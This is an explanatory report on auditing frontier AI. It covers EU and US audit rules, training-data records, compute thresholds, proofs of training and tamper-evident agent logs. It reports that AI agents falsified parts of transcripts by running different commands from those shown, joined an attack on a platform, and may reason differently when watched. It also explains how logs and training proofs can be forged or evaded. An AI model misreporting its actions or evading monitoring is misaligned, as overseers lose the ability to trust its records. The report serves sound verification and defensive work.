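EU legislators explained this choice in the Act's preamble. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but AI systems such as hiring software pose different risks, so the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can extend it to other Annex III uses, and must consider whether enough notified bodies have the capacity to do the work. This argument is about capacity and doesn't establish that self-assessment is as reliable as outside assessment.

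Biometric systems, including those for remote identification of people and emotion recognition, are the only Annex III uses that may require an outside assessment. A provider may assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards recognised under EU law) or common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Delays to the standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so some of the first biometric providers may have to use a notified body. When the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

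Under Annex VII, the notified body examines both the company and the system:

1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice, submitting the technical documentation and a description of its quality management system.
2. The body assesses whether the quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate.
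4. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and runs tests itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory.
5. If all other reasonable means have failed to settle whether the system complies, it can request access to the trained model and its parameters.
6. It issues a certificate if the system complies, or refuses one with reasons.

A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years and is renewable. During that time, the notified body carries out periodic audits and can visit the places where the provider designs, develops and tests the system. It must also assess changes that could affect compliance. Its access to data sets, premises and, as a last resort, the model is broader than what the Illinois act expressly grants.

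AI built into products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure that already applies to the product, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of that procedure. Under Annex I, an AI system generally counts as high-risk only if the product already needs a third-party assessment, so outside checks are much more common there than under Annex III.

General-purpose models do not go through conformity assessment, and the AI Act has no direct counterpart to the annual Illinois audit. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

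### Proposals that would go further

Several US proposals would give outsiders more access than Illinois does. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly committee, the draft would require large frontier developers to retain a federally licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer complied with the law, and the developer would have to give it timely access to unredacted materials, personnel and records. A federal centre would receive the results and could refer cases to the attorney general.

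For three years after its enactment, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which could suspend the Illinois audit. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December 2026.

California's ASSURE Act (AB 1) would have the state, rather than the developer, choose the assessor. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, describes "state-assigned embedded evaluators" for companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk both before using a model internally and before releasing it. In *RTFB*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the bill lowers the computing threshold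 for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the current figure.

Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, so its terms may change. A companion bill, SB 27, would require independently verified monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power between research, risk reduction and serving customers. An auditor checking those reports would need records of computing use, which Illinois's act does not expressly mention.

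Other states are taking smaller steps. Virginia has enacted SB 384, which directs officials to study whether an IVO system would be feasible and what effects it would have. In a letter opposing SB 813, the trade association TechNet also cited an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

| Law or proposal | Must the company undergo it? | What the assessor may see | Who gets the result |
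|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Materials "reasonably necessary", possibly on site without copies | Developer in full; state and public with redactions |
| California AB 1405 | No | Whatever the contract allows | The audited company |
| EU AI Act, Annex VI | Yes, but the provider assesses itself | No outside assessor | Provider; authorities can request the file |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | Yes, for many biometric systems | Documentation and data; the model as a last resort | Provider; authorities learn of certificates and refusals |
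| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | Unredacted materials, personnel and records | Federal centre |

### Where companies and campaigners stand

Anthropic was at first cautious about binding rules but now supports them. In 2024 it expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wanted industry, government and academics to experiment first. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing, with the power to block a release. Under the policy framework Anthropic published alongside the essay, an independent evaluator would review a company's risk report and state publicly whether it agreed with the conclusions.

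Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would see the unredacted report and the company's most capable models, and could question the company. It would also comment on whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. The Illinois act leaves that check to the following year's auditor at best. The evaluator could not keep copies of confidential information. The Illinois act allows developers to impose this restriction but does not require it.

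OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI sees the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The companies' support for SB 315 is weak evidence that they would accept AB 1, because SB 315 lets the developer write its framework, choose its auditor and make the redactions. Mowshowitz lists OpenAI employees who welcomed AB 1, but they were not announcing company policy.

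Trade associations have mostly argued that the AI auditing profession isn't ready. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked proper standards for audits and for auditors' conduct. The Assembly committee treated this as a reason to set rules for auditors before requiring audits. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, raised a similar concern but supported both AB 1405 and SB 813 as a way to establish who is qualified.

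The Chamber and TechNet also objected to the June draft of SB 813, which would have created a seven-member state commission to write AI safety standards. The Chamber argued that seven people couldn't have the expertise to cover medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI, and that established standards bodies were better suited to the job. The final law has no commission and directs the agency to draw on existing standards. TechNet's other objection, that companies would face conflicting rules in different states, is harder to resolve. SB 813 calls for the agency to accept audits done under similar requirements elsewhere, where practicable, but California can't make Illinois or Ohio do the same.

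## What records of data and training would let an outsider check a claim?

A finished AI model is a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. An auditor can use the file to test what the model does, but can't tell from it which books the model learned from, whether the developer filtered out instructions for making nerve agents, or how much computing the training took. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, uses the term "training transcript" for this history, which consists of the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during the run. The technical documentation the EU requires summarises some of this history, but an auditor usually needs the underlying records to test a particular claim.

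| Stage | Record | Claim an outsider could test |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Source, date, licence, and any opt-out in force that day | "We had the right to use this material" |
| Filtering | Filter code and settings, with the volume removed at each step | "We removed instructions for making weapons" |
| Fixing the final dataset | Dataset fingerprint | "This is the data we described to the regulator" |
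| Setting up the run | Code version, configuration, random seeds | "We trained the model by the method we documented" |
| Training | Saved checkpoints, log of computing use | "The model used less computing than the legal threshold" |
| Release | Link from the released version back to all of the above | "We tested the model we released" |

### Where the data came from

A useful provenance record for a web page would include the address, the date of the visit and the site's instructions to crawlers on that date. The date matters because sites change their instructions. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting rights holders who opt out of data mining. A list of websites compiled in 2026 can't show whether a newspaper had already opted out when the developer copied its articles in 2024.

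Provenance records are often poor, even for datasets published for reuse. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A company that copied a wrong licence could accurately record what it saw and still lack permission to use the data. An auditor would therefore have to trace at least a sample of the datasets to their original owners. The study covered public datasets, mostly for fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well the largest developers document their private collections.

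Filtering records let an auditor check whether the amount of data used in training matches the amount left after filtering. Suppose a developer collects 60 trillion tokens (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word). Its records show that it removed 12 trillion as duplicates, 7 trillion as low quality and 1 trillion as hazardous, which leaves 40 trillion. If the training log shows that the model processed 43 trillion, the developer may have repeated some data, which is common, or added text that was never filtered.

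To check that a filter worked, the auditor would need to read samples of what it removed and what it kept, as well as knowing how much it removed. A filter could remove a large amount of text by deleting ordinary chemistry textbooks while keeping instructions for making weapons.

### Fingerprinting a dataset

An auditor also has to know that the dataset on the company's servers is the one the company had at the time. A hash function makes this possible by turning a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common standard that produces 64 characters, changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

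A developer could give a regulator the hash of its dataset in March without revealing any of the data. If the regulator opened an investigation in November, an auditor could hash the stored dataset and compare the result with the March hash. A match would show that the data had not changed since March.

For a dataset of a billion documents, the developer can hash each document, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer prove later that a particular document was in the dataset by revealing only that document and about thirty hashes.

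A fingerprint doesn't show that the developer trained on the dataset. A developer could fingerprint a clean collection, give the hash to the regulator and train on something else. Hashes also match only exact copies, so they give little help in detecting whether a model was trained on reworded versions of its test questions. And if the developer has deleted the data, perhaps because privacy law required it, the auditor has nothing to compare the fingerprint with.

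### What the public gets to see

California and the EU both require developers to publish information about their training data. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post documentation of that data online. The law has applied since January 2026. Developers must disclose the datasets' sources or owners, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. They must also describe any cleaning and give the dates of collection and first use. But the law accepts a high-level summary, and developers may give the number of data points as a general range.

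Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content scraped, though smaller companies can list fewer. A newspaper that finds its domain on the list has good evidence that the provider scraped it, but a domain's absence is much weaker evidence that it wasn't scraped, because the provider may have scraped it without having to list it.

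The template's size bands are also broad. The top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so it covers both a model trained on 12 trillion tokens and one trained on 40 trillion. If the models were otherwise identical, the second would need more than three times as much computation to train. Neither the EU nor California requires a dataset fingerprint in the published summary. An outside reader can look for contradictions with other public information, but only someone with the internal records can check that the summary describes the data used to train a particular model.

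### Code, checkpoints and versions

Engineers change training code constantly, so a record has to identify the exact version that ran. Version-control software such as Git gives each saved state of the code its own hash. The record should also include the configuration file, because the same code can train very different models depending on the settings. With both, an auditor could check whether the developer included the safety training described in its documentation.

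Checkpoints are copies of the model that developers save at intervals, mainly so they can resume training after a hardware failure. They are also evidence of what the model could do when each was saved. If a company claims its model had no dangerous hacking ability when managers decided to continue training, an auditor could test the checkpoint from that week. But checkpoints are large, and companies have little reason to keep most of them once training ends.

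The final record connects a released model to everything that produced it. A hash of the weights identifies the model more precisely than a product name, since a company can change the model behind a name without telling users. But developers often compress a model before serving it to customers, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The developer would therefore need to record the compression step and the hashes from before and after it. It would also need to record each model's parent, because many new models are further-trained versions of older ones.

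These family trees grow quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one major release about every 110 days. At that pace, an auditor who visited once a year would have three or more releases to trace, besides any models the company used only internally. The logs of deployed systems must also include the same identifiers, or nobody can tell which model produced a disputed answer.

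### Does the model exceed 10²⁶ operations?

The frontier AI laws in California and Illinois apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* counts both integer and floating-point operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

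Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token, since many large models use only part of their network at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. About two of these go into making a prediction, and four into working out how to adjust the parameters. The estimate is:

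6 × (4 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (4 × 10¹³ tokens) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 4% below the threshold. The auditor can check it against the hardware. If the developer used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 139 days, or about 12 million seconds, the total is:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × (1.2 × 10⁷ seconds) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The two estimates agree, but the auditor should find out where the 40% utilisation figure came from. Engineers often calculate utilisation from the model's size and the number of tokens it processes per second, in which case the second estimate partly repeats the first. A small error in the figure would also matter, because at 42% the hardware total rises to 1.01 × 10²⁶. The total also depends on the number format, because many chips can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and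 the definition counts each operation equally. Measurements on the chips themselves, or bills from an outside cloud company, would be better evidence.

The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. If this takes another 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the total becomes 1.01 × 10²⁶, which makes the model a frontier model under California law. A developer that kept good records of only its main run would wrongly count the model as below the threshold.

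The rule for counting operations can also determine whether a model crosses the threshold. During reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, at about two operations per active parameter per token, and then learns from them, at about six. If it learns from everything it generates, a quarter of the 5 × 10²⁴ operations goes into generation. Excluding that quarter would reduce the total to 9.98 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. The California definition refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes both steps, but it doesn't say so explicitly. It also doesn't mention computing used to generate artificial training data with another model.

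A detailed log of computing jobs would settle some of these questions. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data for every job. A sample entry lists 96,000 chip-hours on GB200 chips for a model called "m5", the training script and the name of the data mixture. The log is meant to show how companies divide their computing between research and other uses. Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. That error would still be too large to establish whether the example model is over the line, since it exceeds it by only 1%.

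Real models seem to be close to the threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread, had used hardware and prices to estimate 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 models. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov halved a related estimate of the chips involved, from the equivalent of 50,000 to 25,000. Without access to records, outsiders can evidently be wrong by much more than the margin that decides whether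 a model is covered.

A company whose models all stay below the threshold has none of SB 53's frontier-developer duties, however capable the models are. It is also exempt from the Illinois audit requirement, so a company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold never hires the auditor who might have found the mistake.

SB 53's retention duty doesn't cover computing logs, but the California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

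The EU's threshold is lower. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. The example model would exceed that threshold even before reinforcement learning. The paper forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. If developers now need less computing for the same capabilities, as Kaplan's figures suggest, the count could be lower even if the models are just as capable.

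Auditors may get better access to computing figures before any law requires it. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see information about both training processes and how computing is allocated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports how the company allocates its computing. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

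### Why auditors can't simply train the model again

Checking a training record by repeating the training takes as much computing as the original run. For the example model, that means 20,000 chips for another 139 days, or about 67 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $133 million, not including reinforcement learning.

An auditor who reran the training probably wouldn't get the same weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order, and small differences early in training grow as later steps build on them. Even an honest developer could rerun its own code on its own data and get different weights, though the new model would probably have similar abilities. The auditor therefore couldn't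 use a mismatch in the weights as evidence of cheating. Engineers can force a fixed order of calculation, but this usually slows training, and the auditor would then need matching hardware and software.

### Proofs of training

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets an outsider check a training run by repeating only parts of it. The developer saves regular checkpoints and records the data used between them. The checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next with the recorded data, and compares the result with the developer's. Checking every interval would mean repeating the whole run, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes, so the checker tests only a selection. The method was originally meant to let a developer prove that it owned a model. It gives an auditor more than a fingerprint of the final model because, according to *Verifiable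 Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), it aims to prove that a particular training process took place.

Researchers soon found ways to forge these proofs. Rounding differences force the checker to accept results that are close to the recorded checkpoint, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues showed how to work backwards from a finished model, altering data slightly until the data appeared to produce a series of fake checkpoints, with less computing than honest training. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues found forgeries that needed even less computing. For example, if the checker repeats only the intervals in which the model changed most, a forger can train honestly for a few large steps and fake the rest. They concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how deep learning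 works.

A developer could also hide training that happened before the record began. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* describes a company that trains first on its own scraped data and then on an approved dataset. Every checkpoint from the second phase would be real, even though the record would omit the first phase. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this by having the developer commit in advance to a random seed, the number software uses to generate a model's starting weights. A checker who knows the seed can confirm that training began from scratch.

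Choi and colleagues called their broader goal "proof of training data", meaning any procedure that convinces a checker which data produced a model. A model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. Their main test therefore checks whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the passages the developer says it was just trained on. They reported that their checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning research.

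Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that their test was better at confirming declared data than at finding undeclared data. It couldn't reliably detect extra material because the declared passages leave the same traces whether or not the developer added others. This is a serious weakness when checking safety claims, many of which concern what a developer left out of the training data, such as virology papers or the questions from a safety test.

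Liu and Sharma's method adds an entry to a record at every training step. The entry contains fingerprints of the data, the model's weights before and after the step, and the internal state of the training software. Each entry depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry would create a mismatch with the next. The system then repeats a random 1% of steps to confirm that the recorded data produced the recorded change.

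Random checks catch large deceptions much more reliably than small ones. If a checker has a 1% chance of repeating each false step, the probability that *k* false steps all escape is 0.99ᵏ, so a single false step would escape 99% of the time. With 100 false steps, the checker would catch at least one 63% of the time, and with 500, more than 99% of the time. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the detection rates closely matched their theory, and the system almost always caught data tampering at the levels that other researchers have found sufficient to poison a model.

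The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, keeping the record made training take up to 19% longer. That is much less time than a second run would take, but the example model has 200 times as many active parameters as the largest model tested, and adding 19% to its 139 days of training would take nearly four more weeks. Zero-knowledge proofs, which could verify training without revealing the data, are usually still too slow for this.

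The practical version of their system also relies on a small program that runs on the developer's own computers and signs the entries. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or modify this program. That may be reasonable for academic researchers submitting results to a public leaderboard, the use they had in mind, but a large AI company would have far more skill and money to put into breaking the program. Brundage and colleagues think it is not yet feasible for an audit to rule out significant deception by the company.

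This kind of training record covers only its own run, so an auditor would still need the computing log to find a model the company had trained in secret.

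## What should a running AI system log, and how can the log be trusted?

The log is the main evidence of what an AI system did once it was in use. An investigator may need it to explain a disputed decision or reconstruct an accident. The company may need it to notice that the system is getting worse, and an auditor may need it to check that the company is running the version it tested.

Suppose a hiring system gives an applicant a score of 0.64 on 10 January and rejects her. The pass mark had been 0.60 until the day before, when an administrator raised it to 0.70. To explain the rejection, an investigator would need most of these fields:

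| Field | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| Time | Whether the rejection came before or after the pass mark changed |
| System and model version | Whether the company was running the version it had tested |
| Input, or a reference to a stored copy | Whether the system read the right CV, and what it does with the same CV today |
| Output | The score and the rejection |
| Confidence | Whether the system rated this as a close call |
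| Human override | Whether a recruiter reviewed the rejection or reversed it |
| Configuration changes | Who raised the pass mark, when, and by how much |
| Errors | Whether part of the CV failed to load |

Configuration changes are easy to leave out of the log because they don't belong to any single decision. Without a record of the change, the investigator would see that someone with the same score passed on 8 January but couldn't explain why. The override field is also useful when examined across many decisions. If recruiters confirmed all 4,000 rejections in a month, most of them within two seconds, they probably weren't reviewing them carefully.

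A log can hold a reference to the CV, such as its location and hash, instead of the CV itself. This keeps personal data out of the log, but once the company deletes the CV, nobody can run it through the system again.

### The two draft standards

Two technical standards are meant to add detail to the EU AI Act's general duty to log events. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a deliberate division of labour in which the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one fits that content to the Act and shows which legal requirements it covers. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it can presume they meet the requirements it covers.

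In September 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its last draft, and prEN 18229-1 was going through approval after a consultation that opened in May. The European standards body CEN has scheduled publication for mid-2027, which would leave providers about six months before the first logging duties apply.

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the version that went to a vote in November 2025, describes a log entry as a combination of parts. These can include a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person that generated the entry, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. The draft groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

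- operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests and their outcomes
- automated monitoring, such as signs of an attack, bias or declining accuracy
- human oversight, such as an operator stepping in

The provider chooses which events to log according to risk, and must explain its criteria in the technical documentation. It must also explain how accurate the timestamps are and what the system does if the log runs out of memory. An auditor could check the system against these explanations. For example, a provider that promised to log every override but logged only half of them has broken its own specification.

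VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists error codes, their severity, and any retries, fallbacks or escalation among the information logs must capture. These fields help engineers find faults. But a hiring system that rejects an applicant as its designers intended produces no error, so the applicant would have to rely on the logged requests and outcomes.

The draft also contains an information model for structuring the data for different types of event. DIN (2025), the German standards body, lists the annex containing this model as informative, so providers don't have to follow it. Two companies could comply with logs in quite different formats, and an auditor would have to learn both.

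CEN's *prEN 18229-1* is closer to what an investigator needs. For the purposes of the Act, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was working, well enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A provider would struggle to meet that definition without logging the version. The draft also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, so a nightly update that never ran belongs in the log. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it, which may be much longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

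### What changes with agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that let it take actions such as running commands, sending emails or making payments. One task may involve hundreds of tool calls, and their sequence may cause harm even if each call looks reasonable. An agent's log therefore has to link each action to the instructions, information and permissions that led to it.

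*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight things about each action: what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a human approved, what ran, what changed, what information the agent used, which software versions were loaded, and who delegated the task. Recording the proposal separately from the command that ran is useful because other software can alter a command before it runs. It also lets an investigator tell a bad decision by the model from a fault in the tool.

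A log of permissions needs to record more than that someone clicked "yes". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company says that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had no record of one. The confirmation shows only that something happened in the agent's own interface. Zhao wants each permission to cover the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, includes the requested action in its minimum audit fields for agents, but not those details.

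An agent also needs its own identity. If it logs in with an employee's password, other systems will record its actions as the employee's. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, already signs its web requests cryptographically, so the receiving site can check where they came from.

Hand-offs between companies are harder because each company holds only part of the record. Suppose a retailer's agent asks a shipping company's agent to book a lorry. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that the shipper's log include the identity of the retailer's agent, the limits of its authority, and the hash of the retailer's log entry for the request. If the retailer later rewrote that entry, its hash would no longer match the one in the shipper's log.

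### Reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can be very informative. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR used this reasoning to work out why hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence of why it acted. The model generates this text the same way as the rest of its output, and the text doesn't record the calculations inside the network. A hiring model could give lack of experience as the reason for an applicant's low score when her postcode also lowered it. To find out, an investigator would have to change the postcode, run the model again several times, and see whether the scores changed. That test needs the logged input and model version, but not the reasoning text. A model's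 reasoning may also differ when its input suggests that someone will check it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder because its form varies between models, it can expose private data or intellectual property, and a model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Where a company can keep the reasoning, an investigator could treat it like a witness statement, as a source of leads to check against the system's actions.

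### A sample trace

In this invented example, a furniture maker's purchasing agent pays an invoice. The supplier later complains that it never received the money.

| No. | Time | Written by | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Agent software | Employee 217 starts the task "pay the September timber invoice". Agent buyer-3, model version 5.2, instructions version 18 |
| 2 | 09:14:09 | Agent software | Agent opens email 8841; hash of the email stored |
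| 3 | 09:14:31 | Agent software | Agent proposes paying €18,400 to the account ending 7730 |
| 4 | 09:14:32 | Permission server | Rule version 6: payments over €10,000 need approval. Sent to employee 305 |
| 5 | 09:21:50 | Permission server | Employee 305 approves. Text shown: "Pay €18,400 to timber supplier" |
| 6 | 09:21:52 | Payment system | €18,400 sent to the account ending 7730 |

The investigator looks up the supplier's real account number, which ends in 2216, then opens email 8841 and finds the number ending in 7730. The log has no entry showing that the agent checked the company's supplier list, so the agent probably took the account number from the email. The approval rule worked as written, but the approver never saw the account number and so couldn't have caught the mistake. The company could fix the approval screen as well as the agent.

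The trace doesn't show whether a criminal forged the email or broke into the supplier's mailbox. It also can't rule out that the agent looked up the right account through a tool that nobody had connected to the log. And a log of actions can't show whether employee 305 thought about the payment during those seven minutes or approved it without reading.

### Detecting an edited entry

The company might want entry 5 to look better than it was. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most agents keep their logs in a simple file that malicious tools can overwrite. An administrator with access to that file could add the account number to the log's record of what employee 305 saw, and the approval would appear to cover it.

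A hash chain makes that kind of edit detectable. It uses hashes, like the dataset fingerprints described earlier, and each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. To keep the example short, suppose that the log contains only the last three entries of the trace, and that the hashes have four characters:

1. The software hashes the rule check and gets 3f9a.
2. It adds 3f9a to the approval entry, hashes the two together and gets 81c4.
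3. It adds 81c4 to the payment entry, hashes those together and gets d20e.

| Entry | Previous hash stored in it | Hash when written | Hash after someone edits the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | None | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| Approval | 3f9a | 81c4 | 5b77 |
| Payment | 81c4 | d20e | d20e |

An auditor who recalculates the hashes now gets 5b77 for the approval, but the payment entry still contains 81c4. The mismatch shows that someone changed the approval after the software wrote the payment entry.

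The administrator could repair the chain by putting 5b77 into the payment entry and recalculating its hash, which might come out as 9a16. All the links would then match. The only sign of the edit would be the final hash, 9a16 instead of d20e, and only someone who had kept d20e would notice. The permission system for agents described in *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore lets operators store the latest hash outside the system.

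A chain is weakest at its end. According to *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a chain that has lost its newest entries still passes verification, because every remaining link is intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, which had no later entry to check it against. Sealing the entries in batches, each with its own hash, exposed the tampering there too. An attacker who could delete a whole batch along with its seal might still escape detection, unless someone else held a copy.

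### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

An auditor checking a single entry in a hash chain may have to work through thousands of others, some of them confidential. A Merkle tree, described earlier for datasets, avoids this by combining the hashes of all the entries into a single root hash.

If a log has eight entries, the company can prove that entry 5 is one of them by supplying the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 6, the combined hash of entries 7 and 8, and the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. The auditor hashes entry 5 and combines the result with the three supplied hashes in turn. If the final hash equals the root, entry 5 was in the log when the software calculated that root. The proof grows slowly as the log gets longer. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of about 3 kilobytes.

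### Why an outsider should hold the hash

Both methods depend on the auditor having a hash that the company can't replace. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log still requires trust in the company that operates it. The company can solve this by regularly sending the latest root to an outsider, who learns nothing about the entries from it.

The outsider could be a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time it arrived. It could also be a transparency log, a shared list that many parties watch and nobody can rewrite unnoticed. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain when companies in a dispute never agreed on whom to trust, but accept that an authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the companies did agree. For a mandatory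 audit, the law or the regulator could name the outsider.

An outside timestamp shows that an entry existed by a certain time, so a company can't write an approval in June and pass it off as one from March. Auditors can also use it to catch a company that shows them different versions of its log. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the hash chain and Merkle tree never detected this deception, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing the versions with the outside hash revealed it every time.

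A hash protects the log only once the company has sent it to someone outside. If an agent acts once a second and the company sends a hash after every 1,000 actions, someone could rewrite up to the last 17 minutes of the log undetected.

### What cryptography cannot show

A hash chain can show that nobody changed the entries after the software wrote them, but not that the software recorded every event or that the entries were true. If the purchasing agent made a second payment through a tool with no logging, the log would show no visible gap and every hash would match.

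Zhao proves this briefly by comparing two versions of the same month. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of its log. The logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the agent's log can't tell which version happened, however strong the cryptography. The auditor can disprove a claim that every email had permission by finding one that didn't, but confirming the claim requires evidence that no email is missing from the log.

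Zhao also cites a test in which other researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in logs that agent software kept about itself. A hash chain over those logs detected none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software detected all 28.

METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. They did this by running a different command from the one shown in the transcript. A hash chain would have preserved these false entries without detecting them.

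### Finding what the log left out

Numbering log entries helps auditors detect missing ones. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing independent recorders wherever an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to its memory or delegates a task. Each recorder numbers its entries in sequence, so if entry 412 follows entry 410, an auditor knows that one is missing. Auditors can't use the numbering to detect actions that bypass the recorders, because those actions never get a number.

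A stricter remedy is to stop the system from acting until it has stored a record. Records are hardest to keep when a system is overloaded, which is also when an investigator is most likely to need them. *No Decision Without a Record* contrasts this approach with designs that keep running when logging fails. But requiring a record first means that a logging failure stops the whole service. That may be acceptable for a payment agent, but less so for a system that alerts nurses to patients in danger.

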